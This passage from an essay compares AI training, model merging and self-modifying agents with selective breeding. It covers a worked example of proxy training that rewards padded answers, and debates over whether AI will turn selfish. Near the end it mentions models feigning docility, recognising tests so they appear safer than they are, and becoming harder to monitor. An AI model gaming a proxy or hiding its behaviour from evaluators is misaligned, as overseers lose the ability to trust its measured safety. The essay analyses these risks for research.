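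The comparison still led Yoon and colleagues to two useful changes. Because mutation and milder selection preserve diversity in nature, they randomly left out descriptions during fine-tuning and reduced the guidance while generating each picture. On all four sets of images, this worked about as well as the best fixed guidance scale and required no search.

Model merging comes closer to sex because a merged model has two or more parents. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes the usual method for models fine-tuned from the same base:

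child = base + *m*₁ × (parent₁ − base) + *m*₂ × (parent₂ − base)

The letters stand for complete sets of weights. Because the proportions *m*₁ and *m*₂ add up to 1, the base cancels out, and the child is a weighted average of its parents.

For each gene, a plant inherits one of each parent's two versions, and the versions stay intact. Averaging the weights of two models destroys variation. If performance were a linear function of the weights, merging random pairs equally would halve the variance in performance every round and leave about a thousandth of it after ten rounds. Crossing plants at random does not reduce the variance in this way.

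A merged model can outperform both parents, because performance does not depend on weights in a simple way. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes merging a Japanese language model with one specialized in mathematics. The merged model was very good at mathematical reasoning in Japanese, which neither parent could do well. The search for this merger could mix the parents in different proportions in each layer and rearrange their layers. This resembles recombination more than a single average does, because a child can take one layer mostly from one parent and the next mostly from the other.

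Merging models, like crossing plant lines, benefits from differences between the parents. According to *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025), merging works best with diverse models, so its method maintains diversity in an archive of candidates. *EvoGM* (2026) presents a method that scores merged models on validation questions and uses the best ones as parents in the next round. *Darwin Family* (2026) reports that merged models of several sizes improved on their parents, and that merging can continue over several generations. Such comparisons with the parents are fair only if nobody used the test questions to choose the best merged model.

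Self-modifying coding agents pass on program code rather than images or a mixture of weights. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), an agent edits a copy of its own code, and the system scores the new agent on a coding benchmark. The system keeps all the agents in an archive and draws later parents from it. The edits differ from mutations because the agent proposes them to improve itself. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) warns that repeatedly optimizing against a fixed evaluation may encourage adaptation to that benchmark.

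*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) provides some evidence on whether higher-scoring parents have better descendants. AI agents developed training algorithms over many rounds and kept three as parents in each round. In 26 of 50 pairs of parents from the same round, the lower-scoring parent's best descendant was better than the other's, so scores predicted the better parent about as well as chance. However, the three parents had already passed selection, which weakens any correlation between their scores and the quality of their descendants, and some may have had more descendants than others. The result therefore does not show that scores are useless for choosing parents from the full set of candidates.

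Dairy breeders judged bulls by their daughters' milk. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes an earlier system that estimates an agent's potential from its descendants as well as its own score. This estimate is the nearest AI equivalent of a breeding value. It is less stable than a bull's because it depends on which tasks and edits the descendants happen to receive. It also requires extra evaluations.

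### Training on a proxy

Selection can only use differences that already exist among the candidates, but training with gradients can create new ones. Frank describes both processes with one formula:

Δ*θ* = *M* × *f* + *b* + *ξ*

Here Δ*θ* is the change in a set of traits or weights, and *f* is the slope of performance with respect to each of them. The matrix *M* determines how far each one moves. *b* covers changes that do not come directly from this slope, such as momentum from earlier training steps, and *ξ* is random noise. For selection, *M* contains the variances and covariances of the traits among the candidates, so a trait that varies little among them changes little. In the simplest form of gradient descent, *M* applies the same step size to every weight.

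This difference can turn a good proxy into a harmful one. Suppose a model's behavior depends on two independent qualities, problem-solving skill and a habit of padding answers. A benchmark score equals skill plus twice the padding, because the grader gives longer answers higher scores. Usefulness equals skill minus the padding. Among the available variants, the standard deviation is 1 for skill and 0.1 for padding.

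Score and usefulness then have a correlation of 0.96 among the variants, which is high only because the variants barely differ in padding. Picking the best of twelve by score raises usefulness by about 1.6 points, nearly as much as picking by usefulness itself. But if a developer trains on the score with equal step sizes for the two qualities, each unit of added skill comes with two units of added padding, so the score rises by 5 points while usefulness falls by 1.

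A real model has billions of weights, and training rarely changes two qualities as simply as in the example. The example shows only that a developer cannot predict the effect of training on the proxy from a correlation among finished candidates. The effect of a small training step on the target depends on whether the changes that raise the proxy also raise the target. A developer could estimate this by training briefly on the proxy and then measuring the target.

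Training on the proxy can also do more harm than selection, because it can produce a model worse than any of its predecessors, while a developer who selects from twelve checkpoints can at worst end up with the poorest of them. Mild training is less risky, since the first steps often improve real skill as well as the score. Developers combine the two processes when they select among variants that they trained partly on the proxy, and those variants may differ mainly in how well they exploit it.

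Developers, however, can change an unwanted correlation much more easily than breeders can. In the example, they could add training data in which shorter answers score higher. If this exactly cancelled the reward for padding, training would raise only skill, and score and usefulness would increase together. The experimenters who punished OR did something similar but had to wait for suitable mutations, and a breeder has to wait for recombination or find new genes. But adding data works only for problems that someone has noticed, and the new data may have side effects.

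### Breeding and domestication as analogies for AI

Some arguments about AI risk depend on which biological process training resembles. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training to natural selection. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans use contraception. They argue that an AI may likewise not end up wanting what its developers trained it for.

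One critic replies that selective breeding is the better comparison. Breeders choose the animals' living conditions and the behavior to select for, much as developers choose training data and rewards. People bred dogs for their behavior around humans rather than for leaving as many descendants as possible, and most breeds now rarely attack people unprovoked.

The same critic has several reservations. A superintelligent dog might still be dangerous, for example if it replaced its owners with ones it liked better. Breeding depends on random variation, while gradients adjust every weight, so training may remove bad behavior more efficiently. A language model can represent an idea such as human welfare, which a dog's genome does not contain, but it may not act on that idea. Learning in a human brain may therefore work more like training than breeding does, but people cannot choose their brain's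 rewards as freely as developers choose a model's. The critic concludes that no analogy can replace experiments on AI systems.

The breeding records support the point about control, but the results are less reassuring. Holstein breeders controlled which animals reproduced and got the milk they wanted, while fertility declined for decades. Traits that breeders did not select for are a better guide to the unintended effects of breeding than friendliness in dogs, which breeders selected for deliberately.

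*The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, makes a related argument against Dan Hendrycks's warning that natural selection would favor selfish AI systems. Hendrycks relied on three conditions for natural selection: candidates vary, some leave more descendants than others, and descendants resemble their parents. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet these conditions, but point out that dogs bred to be gentle meet them too. They argue that selfishness typically comes from blind selection, whereas AI systems are still domesticated, meaning that humans control which ones get copied and developed further.

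They also list ways AI development differs from ordinary evolution. Engineers can plan large changes instead of waiting for small random ones. Developers also copy ideas from competitors, so useful features spread between lineages, while most plants and animals get nearly all their genes from their parents. A pedigree of models therefore records only part of what each model inherited.

Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated systems can be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could develop AI systems to be lethal. They also agree that systems that copied themselves without human control could go feral and evolve in the way Hendrycks fears.

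One objection is that a selfish system could pretend to be docile while humans are choosing. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. They add that selfishness could build up gradually only if developers failed to select against it at every stage, and say they know of no compelling reason to expect such repeated failure.

Indirect selection could increase selfish behavior without any deception if that behavior were positively correlated with a capability that developers select for, and they did not measure the behavior well. Whether such a correlation exists is an empirical question, and developers who measured the behavior could select or train against it. However, their tests may be less reliable than a breeder's. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that leading AI models can increasingly recognize tests, which plants cannot do,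 and that some models then appear safer than they are. Developers can also monitor models in use, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports signs that several properties that make this possible are weakening.
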